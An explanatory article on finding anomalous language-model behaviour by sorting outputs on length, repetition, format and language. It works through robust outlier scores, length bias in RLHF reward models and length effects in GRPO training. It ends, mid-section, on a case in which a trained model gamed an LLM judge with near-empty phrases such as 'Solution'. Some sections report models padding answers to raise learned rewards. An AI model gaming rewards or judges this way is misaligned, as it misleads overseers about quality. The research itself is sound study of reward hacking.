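# Unusual length, format and language in model outputs as pointers to anomalous behavior

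## Choosing outputs to read by their surface features

Reading a language model's outputs is the most direct way for developers and outside evaluators to find out what it has learned, but they can read only a tiny fraction of them. So researchers often sort the outputs by a simple measurement, such as length or the share of text in a foreign script, and read the ones at the extremes.

The practice predates chatbots. Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), a widely read guide, advises sorting a dataset by anything that comes to mind and looking at the outliers, because these "almost always uncover some bugs" in the data. An unusual model output may come from a bad dataset, a badly designed reward or broken software, but it may also not indicate a problem.

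*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training run in which a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, which would take one person ten years to read at one a minute, day and night. Evaluations of finished models also produce too much text to read, in fewer but much longer outputs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an AI agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent and the helper agents it started generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the helpers' work. *Transect* points out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion.

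Evaluators already use other language models to read outputs, and this helps, but someone has to tell the judging model what to look for, and every token it reads costs money. Pilditch and colleagues add that a judging model produces more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence and makes errors that are hard to verify. Counting tokens costs almost nothing and doesn't require a theory of what has gone wrong, so it is a sensible first step even for a team that can afford a judging model.

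### Where the outputs come from

A token is a word, part of a word or single character that a model reads or writes as one unit. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then goes through further stages of training. During training, developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate example responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as the one that teaches formatting and the basics of following instructions. Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A rollout is one complete answer sampled along the way, the sense in which Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* defines the word. (Usage is loose: in *DeepSeek-R1* a rollout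 is a batch of 8,192 outputs.)

The method of scoring outputs varies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Lambert calls this score "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what people want. A model can therefore raise its score in ways nobody intended, and the best known is writing longer answers. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program or judge checks the final answer, such as by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. DeepSeek-AI chose this method for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models exploit learned reward models in large training runs.

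Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. Training rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for putting its trace between the right tags, but did not score the trace's content. This is probably one reason strange text appears so often in traces.

### Five families of statistic

A surface statistic is a number that a program can compute from the text alone, without judging its meaning. Most useful ones fall into five families.

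- Length: a script counts the tokens in each output, or the messages in an agent's run.
- Repetition: a script measures how much of the text repeats itself. The one in *ReasonXL* (2026), a project that trained models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish, looks for back-to-back repeats of sequences one to five tokens long, for any token that makes up more than 15% of the output, and for runs of four or more identical characters.
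- Format validity: a script checks whether the output has the required parts in the required order, such as a reasoning trace whose tags open and close, followed by an answer where the grader expects one.
- Language or script: a small classifier such as fastText guesses the language of each stretch of text, or a script counts characters from other alphabets. DeepSeek-AI divided the number of words in the target language by the number of all words in the trace.
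- Rare words: a script compares how often each word occurs in these outputs with how often it occurs in some other set, and lists the words with the largest ratios.

*ReasonXL* and DeepSeek-AI designed these measures as training rewards. A researcher can use the same measures to choose outputs to read, but once training has pushed a measure into its ordinary range, few outputs stand out on it. The researcher will probably learn more by sorting outputs by a feature the reward didn't target.

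Keyword search is a related method, but unlike sorting, it finds only the wording its user thinks of in advance. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that scored unexpectedly low on a set of computer-security puzzles. The team read a few transcripts and found refusals, so they searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found only some of the refusals, because the models worded them in many different ways. Sorting by length would not have identified refusals either, but it might have brought up the runs that stopped early, and a reader could then have checked why they stopped.

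After computing a statistic, the researcher sorts the outputs by it and reads a tail sample, meaning some outputs from both extremes. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading agent runs that came close to a message limit, since these may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task. They also suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the model may have found an unintended shortcut.

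Taking a fixed number from the top of the list works better here than reading everything beyond a fixed cutoff, because more ordinary outputs pass the cutoff by chance as the sample grows. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers, illustrate this with draws from a normal distribution. A single draw has a 0.00135 probability of landing three or more standard deviations above the mean. The probability rises to 0.053 for the largest of 40 draws and 0.126 for the largest of 100. Among 5.3 million draws, about 7,200 would pass that cutoff even if nothing were wrong.

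### Unusual compared with what

An output is an outlier only relative to a comparison group, and the choice of group determines which faults can show up. An answer of 2,600 tokens is short for a long proof but far too long for a question asking for the capital of France.

Other answers to the same prompt are the easiest comparison group to obtain, because reinforcement learning already produces them. Since they all share a prompt, its difficulty or peculiarity cannot by itself explain why one answer out of sixteen differs from the rest. However, this comparison cannot reveal a fault that all sixteen share.

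A researcher can compare a model's outputs with those of an earlier checkpoint on the same prompts. DeepSeek-AI noticed in this way that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces partway through training, although no single trace containing "wait" would look odd. The comparison needs some care because changes in training settings can also affect the outputs. The model's answers also became markedly longer at about step 8,200, when the developers raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

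The most informative comparison is often with outputs from the same model or training recipe with one thing changed, such as the dataset, the reward or the instructions. While developing its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI trained models on two versions of the same instruction data, one with the special markers that chat software puts around each turn of a conversation and one without. Models trained with the markers consistently wrote them into their own answers, and their score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. Comparing the two versions revealed the fault and its source, which comparing answers to a single prompt would have missed because nearly all of them had the fault.

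### A worked example

Suppose a model gives seven answers to one prompt, with lengths of 400, 420, 450, 480, 500, 520 and 2,600 tokens. The 2,600-token answer is clearly the one to read. A script that has to make this choice for a million prompts needs a score, but the usual score doesn't work.

The z-score of an output's length is the length minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Here the mean is 767 and the standard deviation is 809, so the long answer, at 2,600, scores (2,600 − 767) / 809, or about 2.3. A common rule flags scores above 3, so it misses this answer. The long answer itself raises the standard deviation, which would be 47 without it.

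A more extreme answer, such as one of 26,000 tokens, would also go unflagged, because no z-score in a group of n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.27 for seven values.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a score built from medians, which a few extreme values can hardly move. The median length is 480. The distances from it are 80, 60, 30, 0, 20, 40 and 2,120, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation, is 40. The robust score is then

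(x − median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation).

The constant 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a normal distribution. The long answer's score is 2,120 / 59.3, or about 36.

| Tokens | Distance from median | Ordinary z-score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| 420 | 60 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 450 | 30 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 480 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
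| 500 | 20 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 520 | 40 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2,600 | 2,120 | 2.3 | 35.7 |

Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest 3.5 as the threshold for investigating a value, so this one clearly qualifies. The exact score of 36 is less reliable, because lengths tend to have a long upper tail even when nothing is wrong. A common remedy is to take logarithms first, which lowers the score for these seven lengths to about 14. The formula also fails when more than half the values are identical, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the score is undefined. This happens with the share of Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, which is usually zero. Sorting by the raw share is simpler in that case.

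### What an outlier can be

A high score is a reason to read the file, but it gives no information about the cause, and the possible causes call for quite different responses.

An output that looks unusual is often a legitimate answer to an unusual prompt, such as a request for a complete packing list for a family of nine or a poem in Thai. Such answers can easily fill the top places in a ranking across many prompts, which is a good reason to compare outputs from the same prompt where possible.

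Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the model. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving users nonsensical text. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an update had introduced a bug into the step that selects the next token, where low-level code gave wrong results on certain graphics processor configurations. OpenAI released a fix. Someone who saw only the garbled text could easily have blamed the model's training.

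Alternatively, the output may be a learned behavior, one that training made more likely. The chat markers in the *Olmo 3* experiment are an example. The software ran correctly and the model reproduced what its training data contained, so the remedy was to change the data.

Reading the prompt is usually enough to explain an unusual output, such as a poem in Thai. It is harder to tell whether the software or something the model learned is responsible, because both can produce the same broken text. One easy test is to run the same checkpoint on the same prompt with different serving software or hardware. If the oddity disappears, the software is the likely cause. Sampling the prompt a hundred more times gives an estimate of how often the behavior occurs, and running earlier checkpoints can show at which stage of training it appeared. The strongest test is to train again without the suspected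 cause, as the *Olmo 3* team did on a small scale, but few people have the resources to do that for every oddity. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with problems in the environment first when measuring what a model can do, since a model that fails because a tool is missing can appear to lack the ability.

Investigating one strange output can also reveal problems in outputs that look normal. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an invented sample of twenty measurements, nineteen of them between 7.36 and 7.92 and one at 17.64. Investigators find that someone had set the instrument incorrectly, which spoiled four of the measurements. Three of the four looked ordinary, so deleting the 17.64 would have left those three in the data.

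## Length growth under a learned reward

Training sometimes changes nearly every output in the same direction, so no single output looks strange beside the others. The best-documented case is answers growing longer under RLHF, which several teams had noticed by 2023 but largely attributed to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF was only extra length. Their models were small and are now old, so the figures describe an early stage of the technique. The method can still be applied to newer models because it needs only the outputs, their lengths and their rewards.

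### Three longer models

The team started from versions of Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had already gone through SFT. They trained a separate reward model on each of three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which people chose between two long answers to a general question.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question sites of Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
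- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under different instructions, for example with a request for unhelpful output added to one of them. No person compared the replies.

They then trained each model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. PPO raises the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength.

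On 500 held-out prompts per dataset, mean answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model answered in a single sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model made much the same point, then added discomfort, safety, personal choice, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". The longer answer doesn't look odd on its own, and its padding is obvious only when compared with the earlier answer.

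### How much of the gain is length

The reward rose in all three cases, but long answers already scored higher than short ones before PPO began. A model could therefore raise its average reward just by writing more. Singhal and colleagues separated this effect from other improvements in four steps:

1. Sort the outputs of both models into buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the SFT model's average reward from the PPO model's.
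3. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of outputs it holds from the two models together.
4. Divide the result by the total gain in reward.

In an invented example with two length buckets, suppose short answers earn a reward of 0 and long ones earn 1. The SFT model writes 80 short answers and 20 long ones, for an average of 0.20. After training, the model writes 20 short answers and 80 long ones, and each earns 0.05 more than an answer in the same bucket did before, so the average is 0.85. The total gain is 0.65, and the gain within buckets is 0.05, or about 8% of the total. The other 92% comes from the shift toward long answers.

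| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the total | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is probably too low, because the two models' answers hardly overlap in length and few buckets contain enough answers from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with λ three times as large, which keeps the new model closer to the old one. The share rose to 15.1% on WebGPT, stayed about the same on Stack (56.5%) and fell to 19.1% on RLCD. Length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

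Stack differs at least partly because its SFT answers already averaged 203 tokens and the limit was 256, which left little room to grow. After PPO, the mean was effectively at the limit, so practically every answer reached it. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length, and one of their later experiments supports this.

### A reward that only counts tokens

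If length explains most of the gain, a reward that ignores the words altogether should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tried one:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in answer y, and L is a target length, which is 156 for WebGPT. An answer of 100 tokens scores 1 − |0.64 − 1| = 0.64, and one of 156 tokens scores the maximum of 1. An answer of 230 tokens, the average under the learned reward, scores 0.53, and one of 312 scores 0. So this reward pushes answers toward a moderate length but not beyond it.

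The team used AlpacaFarm, a set of twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, to choose between each trained model's answers and those of the SFT model. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward won 56% of comparisons and the one trained with the learned reward won 58%. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. The learned reward models were trained on thousands of preference labels but did no better overall than the length-only reward, a formula with one parameter.

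The simulated annotators may favor long answers, which would inflate both numbers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and later work makes it likely. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that GPT-4 also favors verbose answers when it acts as a judge. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, now has a version that corrects for length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the correction raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

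But length alone can't explain the judge's preferences. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length had evidently changed the content too. They guess that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to add description instead. Without the penalty, answers grew even longer and the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Stack shows no such pattern, since all the variants there won 57% to 59%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the learned rewards contributed little beyond length, but weaker evidence that longer answers were no better.

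### The source of the bias

For each prompt, the team sampled eight answers and measured the correlation between length and reward. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The bias toward length was much weaker in the preference data, where the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

Singhal and colleagues investigated how a mild imbalance became a strong correlation by tracking the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. In most of the pairs it separated confidently, people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had given the higher score to a longer answer that people had rejected. Human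 preferences are hard to predict from text and length is easy to detect, so the model relies on length. On WebGPT the finished reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, not far above the 55.7% from always choosing the longer one.

A reward model trained on preferences about harmlessness had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO with that reward did not lengthen answers. The negative correlation makes sense because refusals are usually both short and harmless. Whether PPO lengthens answers therefore depends on the reward. Answers still grew under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They went from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem if the preference data stays the same.

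### Fixes in the original study

Changes to PPO did not help much. The team tried a larger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a direct penalty on length and a rule that dropped long outputs from training. The length penalty made training fail on WebGPT and Stack, and dropping long outputs made it fail on Stack and RLCD. Every run that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the SFT model, got less reward than standard PPO and won fewer than half of its comparisons with it, though some of these win rates were within noise of 50%.

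Changing the reward model's training data had more effect. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, then its correlation with length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
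| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing means discarding pairs until the preferred answer is longer by a given margin as often as it is shorter by that margin. This worked very well on Stack, where the resulting model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. The result suggests that a reward model can learn something other than length from technical answers. On WebGPT, balancing left a reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed.

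A mismatched pair compares an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt, which forces the reward model to learn relevance. Adding such pairs was the only change that lowered the correlation with length on every dataset without reducing accuracy. On WebGPT, the model trained this way averaged 139 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with the standard PPO model, which averaged 230, so the extra length apparently made no difference that the judge could detect. On RLCD, however, the same method produced longer answers than standard PPO and won only 44% of comparisons, and no fix worked on all three datasets.

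### Which outputs to read when every answer has moved

On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after PPO hardly overlap. An answer of 230 tokens is average for the new WebGPT model but would have been an extreme outlier for the old one. Sorting the new model's answers by length doesn't reveal the change, because the longest are only a little closer to the limit than the rest. Comparing its answers to the same prompt doesn't reveal it either, nor does a robust score, because the median has shifted too.

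Length growth has to be measured against the earlier checkpoint on the same prompts. One way to start is to find the length that only 1% of the old model's answers exceed, then calculate what percentage of the new model's answers exceed it. If the result is 2% or 3%, the tail has grown, and those long answers are the ones to read. If it is 60%, the whole distribution has shifted, and a few dozen random prompts, each with its old and new answers side by side, will show the change as well as a sample from the tail would.

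Where there are enough old and new answers of about the same length, the researcher can then match them, as in the bucket analysis, and read them to judge whether anything besides length has improved.

Length growth may be predictable before it starts. Many reinforcement learning runs sample several answers per prompt and record the reward for each, so the correlation between length and reward within a prompt takes almost no computation to calculate. A correlation near 0.7 at the start of training gives good reason to expect longer answers by the end. A low correlation doesn't guarantee stable length, since answers can also grow for other reasons, including under verifiable rewards, which involve no learned preference for length.

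### When longer answers are better

Some of the extra length in these experiments was useful. One sample question in Singhal and colleagues' appendix asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, and discussed the other options at some length.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward information, and that length matters because longer answers usually contain more of it. They had GPT-4 judge variants of its own answers. An answer repeated three times, which added length but no information, won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

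This is good evidence against the crude version of length bias, in which any extra token raises the score. It doesn't show whether readers want the extra information. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose the shorter one.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes human raters as disproportionately favoring longer outputs, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also score longer outputs higher. This preference could be called a bias if the raters would change their choices after reading both answers closely, but preference data doesn't record whether they would.

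Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length depends on the question. They tested two ways of removing the influence of length from a reward model trained on WebGPT. The first was balancing, and the second was *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which gives a reward model two outputs, trains one of them to track length and discards it before reinforcement learning. Both methods brought the correlation between reward and length close to zero, but they also lowered accuracy, from 62.2% to 59.1% with balancing and to 57.9% with ODIN. On test pairs where length seemed to matter to the preference, the error rate rose from 19% to about 45%.

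Their own reward model, which first uses the prompt to set how much weight length gets, reached 63.2% accuracy. The model trained on it averaged 228 tokens, compared with 198 for the SFT model and 261 for the model trained on the ordinary reward model. It won 37% of comparisons against the latter and lost 28%. The split depends on which answer in each pair was longer, so it favors any reward model with some preference for length. Still, the overall accuracy figures support the claim that some of the preference for length is legitimate.

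The growth is probably harmless if the new answers are longer mainly on questions that call for detail. If they are longer on questions with a one-line answer, those are the pairs to read first.

### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have known about this problem for years, and many now select preference data to counter it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordy version of the correct answer at about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

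None of the five passed. The oldest, built on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several of the newer ones had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data.

However, the effect is much smaller than it was. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt on general questions, the correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Singhal and colleagues had measured 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

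Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found a correspondingly small effect. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on chat prompts with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, and without any KL penalty. Its median answer on AlpacaEval grew from 668 tokens to 729, about 9%, whereas the WebGPT model of 2023 had more than doubled its answer length. After training, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 68.8%. Corrected for length, the win rate rose from 4.3% before training to 61.2% after. Starting from a base model exaggerates the gain, because such a model still has a lot to learn about answering questions, but the same recipe also raised an instruction-tuned Llama model from 20.8% to 35.1%. Length accounts for a modest part of the improvement in these runs.

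Newer remedies adjust the trained reward model or its training data. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of reward against length over a large batch of scored answers and subtract it. This takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers and raised scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models. The method assumes that length has no systematic relation to true quality, which Bu and colleagues dispute. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead rewrite answers so that only the length or only the content changes, and retrain the reward model on the results. Their diagnostic, useful even without retraining, is to rewrite the answers in a pair at several other lengths with the same meaning. If the reward model reverses its choice in more than half of the comparisons, they conclude that length drove the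 original choice.

A correction for length bias can appear to work when prompts are pooled, yet overcorrect within individual prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reran Huang and colleagues' method on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four modern reward models all ended up penalizing length on AlpacaEval, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. Reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt depends on the correlation within prompts, so the pooled figure is misleading for that kind of training.

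Lamparth and colleagues also tested the simplest remedy, subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The largest penalty cut mean length from 204 to 170 tokens without changing accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 41% while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty showed neither change. A likely explanation is that hedging takes up tokens, so the penalty discourages it, and reward models already prefer answers that don't hedge. A team that tracked only length would have missed the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence.

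The paper surveyed 30 published works on fixing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect. It recommends measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) in the trained model's own outputs, because test answers written by other models can't show what the trained model has learned to do.

Length growth can also return when answers are scored with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt that a language model checks one at a time. Many developers now score open-ended answers this way. Many of the criteria ask whether something is present, so an answer that mentions more things tends to satisfy more of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with rubrics on medical and scientific questions. Even when a strong model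 checked the rubric, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Criteria that ask for something to be present were correlated with longer answers that made more claims, and with lower ratings from the judges without the rubric. The correlation doesn't establish that these criteria were the cause, though that is plausible.

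*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the mean length of answers to professional questions grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900 in both. Answers grew longer with every model the team used to check them, in runs with no effective KL penalty. The team says its data cannot distinguish useful elaboration from exploitation of the reward. It stored the answers from before and after training, so someone could still read a sample of them in pairs.

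## Truncated, padded and near-empty answers in reinforcement learning

Training with verifiable rewards avoids the length bias of reward models, but answers may still grow until the software cuts them off at the token limit, or shrink to a few words. Counting tokens detects either problem but doesn't identify the cause.

### A run that filled its token limit

Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small run meant to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The reward was −|20 − n|, where n is the number of characters, so a 20-character summary scored 0 and an 80-character one scored −60. The software stopped every answer at 256 tokens. Less than 1% of the way through the dataset, the model was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers, whatever the post.

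The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI also used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, eight in this run, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Once all eight answers had the same length, they all had the same reward, so the numerator of every advantage was zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, but software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) With every advantage at zero, only the KL penalty still had any effect. The optimizer reduced the divergence from the original model to about 0.05, while the reward stayed flat.

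A single short answer would have restarted the learning, but the model no longer wrote any. If seven answers had 256 characters and the eighth had 40, each long answer would get a reward of −236 and the short one would get −20. The short answer's advantage would then be about 2.5, and each long answer's would be about −0.35.

Mukherjee calls this reward hacking, but that seems the wrong term because the model hadn't found a way to score well. The padding earned about −236, far less than an ordinary one-sentence summary. The run had collapsed, and the write-up doesn't establish what started it.

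The problem would have shown up in the share of answers that reach the token limit and in the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. Sorting the eight answers by length would not have revealed it, because none of them was an outlier within the group. Rewards are also equal when every answer in a group is correct, and *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that such groups became steadily more common during training. Reading an answer or two from the groups with equal rewards is enough to distinguish success from collapse.

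### How GRPO can favor long wrong answers

In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the training loss by the answer's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is −0.01 for a 100-token answer and −0.001 for a 1,000-token answer. Training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly, so wrong answers tend to become longer. Correct answers have the opposite bias, because training encourages each token of a short answer more strongly than each token of a long one.

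Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was improving only slowly, and Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, as the length explanation predicts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because Dr. GRPO changes two parts of the algorithm at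 once.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) offers a more general explanation. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize redundant text. The paper treats reasoning as a series of steps, some of which make no progress, and proves that such a reward leads to redundant steps under any training algorithm. This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, because dividing by length adds a further incentive to lengthen wrong answers.

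A researcher can look for this bias by tracking the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. The comparison should be between answers to the same prompt, because hard problems produce answers that are both longer and more often wrong. If only the wrong answers are getting longer, the loss code is the first thing to check.

### Longer answers to problems already solved

Correct answers can also get longer, even on problems that give the model nothing more to learn. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a model answered correctly in every sample at the start of training. GRPO gets no signal from such problems, for the same reason that Mukherjee's run stalled. The model's answers to them still got longer during training, whether or not the problems were in the training set. The same happened under SFT. Wu and colleagues call this length shift.

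They also counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. These words became more frequent on both easy and hard problems, with a larger increase on hard ones. They explain this by suggesting that training on hard problems makes the model more inclined to reconsider in general, even on problems where doing so is useless. The counts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

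Problems the model solved from the start are good for comparing old and new answers. The old answers were already correct, so most of the added text is probably unnecessary.

To reduce length shift, Wu and colleagues use a method called Dynamic Outlier Truncation, which relies on the lengths within each group:

1. Sample 32 answers to a problem, and continue only if all of them are correct.
2. Set a cutoff at the mean length plus three standard deviations.
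3. Shorten any answer that exceeds the cutoff by at least 32 tokens.
4. Score the shortened answer again and train as usual.

Suppose a group has 32 correct answers, 31 with 500 tokens each and one with 3,000. The cutoff is about 1,900 tokens, so the long answer loses its last 1,100. If that part contained its final result, its reward falls from 1 to 0 and its advantage from 0 to about −5.5. Truncation therefore creates a strong training signal against the long answer in a group that would otherwise have given none.

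The largest possible z-score is lower in smaller groups, so a threshold of three would never shorten anything in a group of eight. The threshold can only take effect in groups of at least eleven answers.

The rule shortened fewer than 0.5% of answers. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They report that its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 30.0% to 52.2%, while its mean answer length fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. Most of the improvement came from the rest of the recipe, which reached 51.5% accuracy at 6,879 tokens without the outlier rule. Adding the rule cut the mean length by about 1,700 tokens. Applying the cutoff to every group, including those with wrong answers, lowered accuracy to 47.8%. Thresholds of one or two standard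 deviations made training collapse.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues conflicts with *DAPO*. *DAPO* gave every token in a group equal weight, so that long answers full of gibberish would receive their full penalty, and reported that length then grew in a healthier way. When Wu and colleagues added equal weighting to their own recipe, the mean length on AIME rose from 5,151 tokens to 6,334, which they attribute to the greater total weight it gives to long answers. Whether this extra weight lengthens or shortens the output may depend on how many of the long answers are correct.

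### Opening phrases that a judge accepted

At the other extreme, answers can shrink to almost nothing and still earn the full reward. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model using another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and output yes or no. In one run, answers shortened sharply to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged, neither of which happened in a normal run.

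The team looked at the answers and found only opening phrases such as "Solution", "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge consistently marked as correct. The average reward would not have revealed the fault, because the faulty judge produced the reward.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage that each judge accepted.

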